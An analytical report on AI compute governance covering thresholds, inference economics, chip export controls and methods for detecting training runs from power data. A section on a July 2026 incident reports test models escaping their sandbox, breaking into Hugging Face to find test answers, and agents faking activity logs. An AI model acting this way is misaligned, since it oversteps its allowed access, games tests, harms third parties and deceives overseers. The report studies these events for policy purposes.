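In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated this rate from more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction, published between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If h is the halving time in months, then after t months:

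FLOP needed for the same performance = original FLOP × 2^(−t/h)

The European and American thresholds both date from late 2023. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, it halves 4.5 times in three years, falling by a factor of about 23. The table shows how much compute a developer would need at the end of 2026 to match a model trained with exactly the threshold amount in late 2023.

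| Halving time | Reduction over three years | To match a 10^25 model of late 2023 | To match a 10^26 model of late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

At the central rate, performance that once took 10^26 FLOP now takes less than half the European threshold. The required compute takes just over two years to fall tenfold, which is the gap between the American and European thresholds.

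GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 fit this rate reasonably well. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At a halving time of eight months, matching it should have taken about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 came out. The formula from the first section gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most public tests, so progress in this case was somewhat faster than the central estimate.

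The rate is less certain than the formula implies. It is estimated from errors in predicting text, which may not track the ability to break into a network, and it leaves out most of what reinforcement learning has added since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead places models on a common scale of ability across many tests, and finds rates that are higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggest that most of the gain since 2012 came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and that the benefit grows with the amount of compute. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the average implies, so a low threshold may become outdated more slowly than a high one.

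#### Algorithms or inference

McCandlish's disclosure shows that a threshold missed capable models, but not that inference compute was the reason. If a model reached the frontier only by generating long answers, it would be no better than older models with the same training compute when all of them answered briefly. If better training methods were responsible, it would outperform them at every answer length. The public test results that Ruiloba Portilla collected seem to fit the second explanation better, since later models scored higher with the same number of tokens.

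In practice the causes overlap. Teaching a model to use a long chain of thought well is an improvement in training methods, but part of the benefit comes through inference. A company could describe such training as a better algorithm, and a customer would see the result as a benefit of paying for more tokens.

Redesigning the law to count inference compute would not help it catch a model that reaches the frontier on 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training and answers in a few paragraphs. Algorithmic progress would have undermined a fixed threshold even if reasoning models had never appeared, though probably more slowly.

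### How many models cross each line

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold more likely to miss dangerous models, while larger budgets and cheaper chips tend to bring more models above it, including many that are no longer exceptional.

Kumar and Manning forecast the second effect in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. But they expected the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date to stay much steadier, at a median of 14 to 16 a year.

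Epoch AI counted 33 models above the European threshold in June 2025. To reach the forecast range, that total would have to grow by 38% to 89% a year for three and a half years, or by an average of 20 to 78 new models a year. That seems attainable, because many companies can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP at current prices.

The forecast for 10^26 looks less reliable after McCandlish's disclosure. It assumes that leading developers will keep putting more compute into single models, as they did until 2024. If one of the leading companies kept most of a year's releases below 10^26, the lower end of the forecast range is more plausible than the upper end. His statement also matters for the counts themselves, because companies seldom publish their training compute and outside researchers have to estimate it.

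The European and American thresholds therefore increasingly err in different ways. The AI Act's threshold is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and 200 models could not all fit that description. Most would be harmless by the standards of 2028, and the Commission would have to process their notifications and any claims for exemption. The American threshold covers fewer models but already misses some at the frontier.

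A long list has some value if danger depends on absolute ability. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to help someone make a weapon, a model that reaches this level is dangerous even when a hundred others have reached it too. Better algorithms will steadily reduce the compute needed to build such a model. A threshold meant to catch these models should therefore fall over time, while one meant to pick out the few leading models should rise as training runs grow. A single fixed number can't do both, and the laws don't make clear which purpose their thresholds serve. The European definition refers to the most advanced models, while California's refers to deaths and damage.

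### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. OpenAI was measuring how good the models were at hacking and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models got out of their isolated test environment and searched for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had told them to leave or to attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part.

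People who argued for laws on advanced AI had this sort of event in mind, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. She could have meant the compute threshold or the definition of which incidents are serious enough to report. A reportable incident has to involve a frontier model, so the compute threshold could in principle have excluded this one. Mission Local takes her to mean the severity of incidents. That reading is more likely, because two months before the governor signed the law, xAI had released Grok 4, which Ord's estimate puts above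 10^26 FLOP.

The state's own explanation was about the type of incident. A spokesperson for Snow's office said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the main reportable categories are unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and loss of control over a model that leads to death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

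One further category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is open to argument because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

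#### Whether release mattered

If someone had died in the July incident, OpenAI would probably not have been excused from reporting it just because the models were unreleased. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident doesn't require the model to be on the market, and large developers must already assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Some accounts put more weight on the models still being under test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation.

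Release matters more for what the law requires of a developer beforehand. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. OpenAI's wording would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, so an injury would no longer be required. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One expert suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that costly new duties might also protect OpenAI's lead over competitors, which resembles Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's proposal.

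#### A gap the legislature made

To meet opponents' concerns, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust parts of the law by regulation, and so might have allowed a quicker correction.

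State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Wiener believes it would have covered the July incident because it had more ways to trigger the state's involvement. If he is right, a law with broader duties would have covered the incident without a lower compute threshold. Lowering the threshold in SB 53 would have changed nothing, because the incident caused no death or injury.

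California's government has since moved towards the same conclusion. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include wider incident reporting and independent testing during training. It also cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases soon after OpenAI did, though SB 53 required none of these disclosures.

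To know how often the compute threshold misses dangerous models, a regulator would need reports of serious incidents involving models both above and below it. Developers can currently keep most incidents to themselves in either case, so a lack of reports about models below the threshold is weak evidence that they are safe.

### Does more compute still mean more danger?

Newsom made a version of the argument against compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, but he signed a law with the same compute figure a year later.

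Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had made the argument in detail in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that the thresholds governments had set were shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to be useful, and that scaling laws do not predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also noted that training FLOP doesn't account for the gains from tools and step-by-step prompting.

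Her examples include small models that overtook much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters and came out seven months earlier. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The formula from the first section gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon, so the smaller model used about a fifth of the compute. That difference is larger than seven months of average algorithmic progress would explain, so some of it must reflect how well each developer used its compute.

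Hooker's prediction has proved more accurate than the reply that any change would be gradual. She doubted the thresholds before the first reasoning model existed, and within two and a half years a leading developer was training frontier models with less compute than the American threshold.

One argument for compute thresholds is that, with the same methods, more training compute still produces a better model. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this at every token budget, though if his estimates for closed models like Anthropic's are too high, the advantage of more compute at the top of his range would need rechecking.

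*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) adds a reason to keep watching the largest training runs. A better algorithm lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but it also lets the developers with the most compute reach higher performance than before. The paper argues that these developers will therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will reach the same abilities later and more cheaply. On this view, a high threshold gives governments time to study a new danger in a few large models before it appears in many small ones.

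That argument assumes that the biggest spenders also have the best methods. Most developers now keep their methods secret, and one with better methods could reach the frontier with less compute than its rivals. A developer may also have good commercial reasons not to train the largest model it can. Both possibilities weaken the link between compute and capability across companies, which a regulator has to compare, though the link remains strong within each company.

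Developers can also identify a dangerous model by testing its abilities, as OpenAI did with its upcoming Astra model. Less than a month after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. OpenAI paused some internal work with the model until stronger security was in place. The threshold was based on hacking ability, so it would have applied regardless of training compute, but OpenAI could run the test only once the model existed.

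A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover a developer that applied Anthropic's methods with ten times as much compute, and the resulting model would probably deserve scrutiny more than any Claude model below the threshold. In the meantime, the law would not require a transparency report for the smaller model that showed those methods worked.

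## Is inference compute harder to concentrate than training compute?

Governments can try to influence AI through its hardware, because training and running a model both require chips. This is easiest when the work takes many chips in one place, as a large training run does. Much inference can run on a few chips almost anywhere. But if the best results take a large enough amount of inference, only those who own many chips will be able to get them often.

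### Chips that work in step

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text and then combine their results to update the model's parameters. None of them can start the next batch until this exchange ends, so one slow connection delays them all. Developers therefore usually put the chips on one site and link them with very fast networks, and the site needs enough power to run them all.

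Inference is easier than training to split across data centres. Different customers' questions are independent, so separate sites can answer them. Repeated attempts at a single problem can also run in separate places, as long as someone collects the results. Ord therefore expects a shift towards inference to reduce the need for very large data centres, which would make it harder for governments to find new frontier models by watching the biggest sites. In his February 2025 version, Ord adds that governments would lose some bargaining power, because an offer of faster approval for power plants matters less to a company that can spread its chips across many sites.

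Some training can be spread across sites in the same way as inference. During reinforcement learning, separate sites can generate the model's attempts, as long as they periodically receive the updated parameters.

### Why a large model needs several chips

Chips handle a request in two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* analyses in detail. In the first, called prefill, they process all the tokens of the prompt together, and their arithmetic speed sets the pace. In the second, called decoding, they write the answer one token at a time. For every new token they have to read the model's parameters from memory again, and the arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting. The pace then depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chips can read per second:

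time per decoding step ≥ bytes read from memory ÷ memory bandwidth

Epoch AI uses Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, as an example. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 GB. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 TB per second, so it can read all the parameters once in about 0.87 milliseconds.

Doing this for one user at a time would waste most of the rack. Operators instead process many requests together, a practice called batching, so that one reading of the parameters yields a token for every user in the batch. Each user adds a little more to read, because the chips store intermediate results for the text so far (the KV cache). For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's figures give:

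memory time for a whole batch ≈ 868 + 0.5 × number of users, in milliseconds

A batch of 100 users takes 918 milliseconds and a batch of 800 takes 1,268, so the rack generates eight times as much text in 1.4 times the time. Larger batches keep helping until about 870 users, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit is 130 users.

Batching favours large services. An operator with 100 users needs almost six times as much rack time per answer as one with 800. But an operator who samples hundreds of answers to one question can fill a batch without other users, so small operators are at less of a disadvantage with repeated sampling than with a single agent working through one long chain of steps.

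Memory capacity also sets a minimum number of chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from the generation before the GB200, has 80 GB of memory, so the parameters of Kimi K2.6 alone fill more than six of them. Chips that share a model must exchange results for every token, which requires fast links. But a single server or rack can provide those links, and each rack can run independently of the others.

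Long tasks need still more memory. By Epoch AI's figures, the stored results for a conversation of 128,000 tokens take about 4 GB, so 870 such conversations need about seven times as much memory as the model itself. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, writes that long conversations force operators to move some of this data to slower kinds of memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that chips running agents can run out of memory while they still have arithmetic speed and bandwidth to spare, and identifies the links between chips as the next bottleneck. Running agents well therefore takes better hardware than answering short questions.

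### How many copies a cluster can run

Suppose a company has trained a model like Kimi K2.6 on 100,000 GB200 chips and now switches them all to inference. The chips fill about 1,389 racks. After adjusting its calculation to match real tests, Epoch AI estimates that one rack can write about 400,000 tokens per second for requests with 8,000-token prompts. For the whole cluster:

1,389 racks × 400,000 tokens per second ≈ 560 million tokens per second

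Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the cluster can run about 16 million copies of the model at once, counting each active session as a copy. This fits an estimate Ord cites from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects "millions" of copies when a developer uses its training chips for inference.

Longer prompts reduce the number sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with the shortest prompts it considered, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Heavier inference reduces the number in proportion. The table applies both effects to the example.

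| Tokens in each prompt | Copies with ordinary inference | Equivalent number if each task takes 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 16 million | 160,000 |
| 128,000 | 400,000 | 4,000 |

A factor of 100 is plausible. The example assumes answers of 1,000 tokens, but reasoning models generate 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per question, according to Nvidia figures published by the market research firm TrendForce (2026).

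The figures for long prompts are probably too low for real agents, because Epoch AI assumes the model processes every prompt from scratch, while an agent that keeps working on the same task can reuse stored results from earlier steps. The figures would be lower for a leading model, which is probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Kimi's developer charges $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. If Kimi's price is close to its cost and half of OpenAI's price is margin, as Epoch AI guesses, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. The estimate of 16 million copies would then fall to about 4 million.

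### Reasons to expect dispersal

A small open-weight model can run on ordinary equipment. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up 4 GB, which fits in the memory of many laptops.

Some much larger models can also run on a desktop computer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 336 GB, but generating each token for a single user requires reading only about 18.5 GB. A high-end desktop with 512 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 800 GB per second could therefore generate up to about 43 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

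The same machine is poorly suited to heavy inference. Writing ten million tokens at that speed would take almost three days. Writing 100 million, the budget AISI gave agents for its simulated network attack, would take almost four weeks. Agents read more than they write, and reading is faster, so a real task would take less time. A patient person could still complete one long job this way, but not thousands.

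Decoding depends heavily on memory, so a chip can be good at inference and comparatively weak at training. This extends the useful life of older chips and gives manufacturers a reason to design new ones for inference. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras announced a plan to divide the two stages of a request between their products, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 would handle prefill, and Cerebras's CS-3, a processor the size of a silicon wafer with its memory on the chip, would handle decoding. The companies have not published performance figures or named any customers. The plan adds a second supplier but still relies on Nvidia's advanced chips, so it does little to make inference possible without them.

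Ord also expects the structure of the industry to change. Selling access to a language model has resembled selling software, with a large upfront cost and a small cost for each new customer. Such markets tend to end up with a few big companies. If most of the cost comes from inference, it grows with every customer, and smaller companies may find it easier to compete. But batching favors larger companies, because a company with few customers can't keep its racks fully used.

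More companies can supply inference than can host a giant training run, so Ord thinks export controls on chips, data centre monitoring, and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers will probably do less to stop the spread of AI.

### Reasons to expect concentration

Ord also makes the opposite case. He supposes that training compute levels off while the inference behind each answer grows a hundredfold. At the scale at which companies use leading models, inference would then make up most of the total cost, so a thief who copied a model's parameters would save relatively little. In February 2025 he argued that the parameters are worth only what it would cost to train an equivalent model, and that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. By October he had softened his view and thought that heavy inference would only "somewhat" reduce the value of protecting the parameters.

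The argument extends to open-weight models. When a model's ability comes from training, its developer has already paid for it and everyone who downloads the model benefits, but when the ability comes from long chains of reasoning, every user has to pay for the compute to run them. Open-weight models would then be less useful to the public and less dangerous if misused.

Ord's last point is about the first systems that can do a person's job. If they got their ability from pre-training, they might cost much less to run than a person's salary, and their owner could put them to work at once and use the profits to buy chips for more copies. But if their ability depends on more inference, they might cost more than the people they could replace, because each tenfold increase in inference can raise the running cost by up to ten times. Researchers could then study them and show them to policymakers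 before they changed the economy. In an early example, the larger run of OpenAI's o3 preview on the ARC puzzles cost far more than paying people to solve them.

The stock of chips has grown so large that even systems that need a lot of inference compute could do a lot of work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component that limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run agents based on today's most capable models around the clock, supplying the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If a future system needed 100 times as much inference, the same chips would supply the hours of 1.4 million to 7 million. That is far below the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, but it would be an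 enormous research staff for a single AI company. Ord's delay would therefore hold back the wider economy more than AI development.

#### An open-weight model against Firefox

A recent experiment bears on the claim that heavy inference makes open-weight models less dangerous. When a software company publishes a fix for a security flaw, an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw, then exploit it on computers that haven't installed the update. Epoch AI gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

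Inference at that price would not deter a criminal group, let alone a government. The result fits the exception that Ord added in October 2025 for people who need high performance on only a few tasks. An attacker needs only one working exploit, whereas a company serving GLM-5.3 to millions of customers needs a data center. Heavy inference requirements therefore limit large businesses built on open-weight models much more than they limit attackers who use those models.

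Such abilities also become available for download soon after they appear in closed models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that GLM-5.3 is as skilled at cyberattacks as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

### What falling prices change

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. If that continues, the time it takes to cancel out a hundredfold increase in inference is:

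months = 12 × log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Ord's period in which the first human-level systems are too expensive for wide use could last 25 months if prices fall ninefold a year, or eight months if they fall 900-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, so planners have little precedent to follow.

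Someone with a stolen model benefits much less from falling inference prices. Much of the fall comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones, but a thief has only the model they stole, which gets cheaper to run only as hardware and software improve. According to Epoch AI (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate a hundredfold saving takes more than 11 years. Software brings some further savings. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass, which Epoch AI estimates raises a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. A thief would still often do better to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability that costs less to run.

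Falling prices therefore weaken Ord's argument about the first human-level systems more than his argument about theft. They also make open-weight models more dangerous over time, since people with smaller budgets can afford a given ability with each new release.

Prices for the most capable models may not fall in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens companies process has been growing about tenfold. It expects a shortage to raise the price of large models and push ordinary users to smaller, cheaper ones. The estimate of demand is rough because token counts mix large and small models. Li and Bye think demand could instead fall short, leaving more agents than there is work for. In a shortage, those who already own chips, or can outbid others for them, would have the best AI largely to themselves.

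### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the total stock of AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by early 2026, and the stock has grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further during that period, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the data did not yet include sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

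Inference capacity has grown faster than these figures suggest. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Independent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year.

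| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total computing power | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4.1-fold | 6 months |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |

The largest data centres have kept growing, although Ord expected inference to reduce the need for giant sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so its share of the world's total appears to be rising. Companies may be building these sites mainly for training, or because one large site is cheaper to build and supply than many small ones. Inference can be spread across many sites, but its growth has not so far stopped companies from building larger ones.

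The largest AI data centers rank differently by electrical capacity than by computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest by electrical capacity in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

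Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

The use of AI computing power is less concentrated than its location. Epoch AI found that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Other users probably include smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and services that recommend products or generate images. This could change in the next few years, especially if Anthropic and OpenAI come to use a larger share.

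### Chip supply as a lever

A large training run takes up a surprisingly small part of this stock. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At Denain and Wu's 15 to 35% of peak speed, over 90 days:

H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.15 to 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 37,000 to 86,000

That is less than 1% of the early 2026 stock. Even Grok 4, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have needed at most 3% of that stock for 90 days. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two to five days if it did nothing else. Horinger, with the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s, would take one to two and a half months for the same run, assuming that its Huawei chips work as efficiently.

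Limiting a country's chip supply is therefore a weak way to keep it from training one model above the American threshold, unless the limit is extremely tight. It has a much greater effect on what the country can do with a model afterwards. With 72% of the world's computing power to China's 10%, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. It could also run many more of the experiments that take up most of a developer's research compute. As models rely more on inference, a country's or company's total stock of chips becomes a better guide to its power than the size of its largest training run.

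#### Export rules and inference performance

Export controls limit inference effectively only if they cover the chip properties that inference depends on. The US rules of October 2023 set their main limits by arithmetic performance, which matters most for training. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, at 4 TB per second against 3.35. Matching a group of H100s in training would take almost seven times as many H20s. But decoding is usually limited by memory bandwidth, and in that case an H20 can generate tokens at least as fast as an H100. In April 2025 the US government began to require export licences for the H20, under new criteria covering memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. It later agreed to license some sales.

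By Li's estimates, a government that tracked only arithmetic capacity would have seen it grow 2.6-fold in a year and missed much of the growth in what the chips could do for agents. High-bandwidth memory may be a better target for controls, because inference depends on it and chipmakers are short of it. AI chips used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory produced worldwide in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

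Smuggling is a more serious problem for controls on inference than for controls on training. A smuggler who wants to train a frontier model has to gather and link tens of thousands of chips, but a single smuggled server can run inference on its own if it has enough memory to hold the model. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

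## Is inference compute harder to monitor than training compute?

A government can know where chips are without knowing what they are used for. To apply a training-compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how much computation went into one model, but to regulate inference it would need to know who used the model, how much and for what purpose. That information is spread over far more events, many of them private.

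### One long job and countless short ones

A training run of 10^26 FLOP occupies roughly 37,000 to 86,000 H100s for 90 days. An inspector can detect it at any time in that period and needs to do so only once. Few organisations own or can rent that many chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this concentration among the properties that make compute suitable for verification, and adds that inspectors can measure compute through operations per second, memory and the connections between chips. The run also produces a single set of parameters that a regulator can test and trace to a named developer.

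A single inference job, by contrast, can be a tiny share of a service's traffic. A service that gives a billion 1,000-token answers a day writes 10^12 tokens, and the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one simulated network attack are 0.01% of that. Monitors also can't tell from the volume alone whether a job is harmful. A company searching its own software for flaws may use the same model, as many tokens and much the same commands as a criminal searching someone else's.

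If an agreement restricts training but permits inference, inspectors only need to establish that chips are running existing models and not training a new one. Physical measurements can help with that, though they can't identify a harmful request. The table compares the places where an outsider could look.

| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, locations and total power | The most computation a site could perform | The size of a company's facilities, but nothing about its users |
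| Patterns in power use and other chip readings | Whether chips are probably training a model or running one | The type and timing of work, but not its content |
| A cloud provider's customer and billing records | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | Customers' identities and clues to their business plans |
| A model operator's logs | Which account asked for what, and how many tokens it used | Private conversations and trade secrets |
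| Recomputed samples of declared work | That a particular model produced a particular output | The sampled data, unless a secure facility withholds it from the inspector |

### Chips, power and location

The number and speed of a site's chips limit how much computation it can perform, and its power capacity provides a check on that estimate. Colossus 2 has roughly 630 watts of capacity per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, a site that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days would need 23 to 54 megawatts, and more if its chips were less efficient. A grid operator would know about a load of that size. But many ordinary data centres draw as much, and an AI site could use the same power to serve customers instead of training a model.

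Chip counts also go out of date when chips move. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia plans to require location checks from specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They could therefore show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not whether it is in Singapore or the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor.

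### The rhythm of training

The chips in a large training run pause about once a second to exchange results. Their power use drops by around 30% during each pause, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Inference usually lacks this pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times and the serving software regroups them at every step.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could pick out this pulse even when the pulse sped up and slowed down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, at only two readings a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate means about three false alarms a day at every site. The paper therefore combined the results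 over a whole day, which lowered the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%.

They also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. Most attempts failed. The most successful method escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but in a small training experiment it needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss. If that held for large models, an operator could sometimes hide a run, but would need nearly twice the compute.

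These results rest on simulated power readings, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities secret. Kimpson and colleagues based the training side on published measurements, but they haven't checked the inference side they built against real readings. Some honest inference could also set off the alarm, such as running a large batch of documents through a model, because the chips may repeat the same steps in unison.

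*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. A classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training came when the software updated the model's parameters.

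Chips also report their power use, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) applied a classifier to nine such readings, taken once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip, and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. The readings contain no prompts, training data or parameters. However, an operator who controls the software could falsify them, so the method needs hardware that protects them from tampering. Accuracy also fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult kinds of disguised training that the classifier had not seen.

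Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when there are many chips to monitor. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified about 3% of non-training work as training when tested on runs not used to train it. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000 chips running only permitted inference. An inspector would have to check whether the results from many chips agreed over time before drawing a conclusion.

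*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what work a chip will do, the inspector records the current it draws during that work, and software later flags anything that looks different. On one H200, the software caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference on the test day, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test shows that the method works on a single chip with a model of only 168 million parameters, but not yet that it works at the scale of a data centre.

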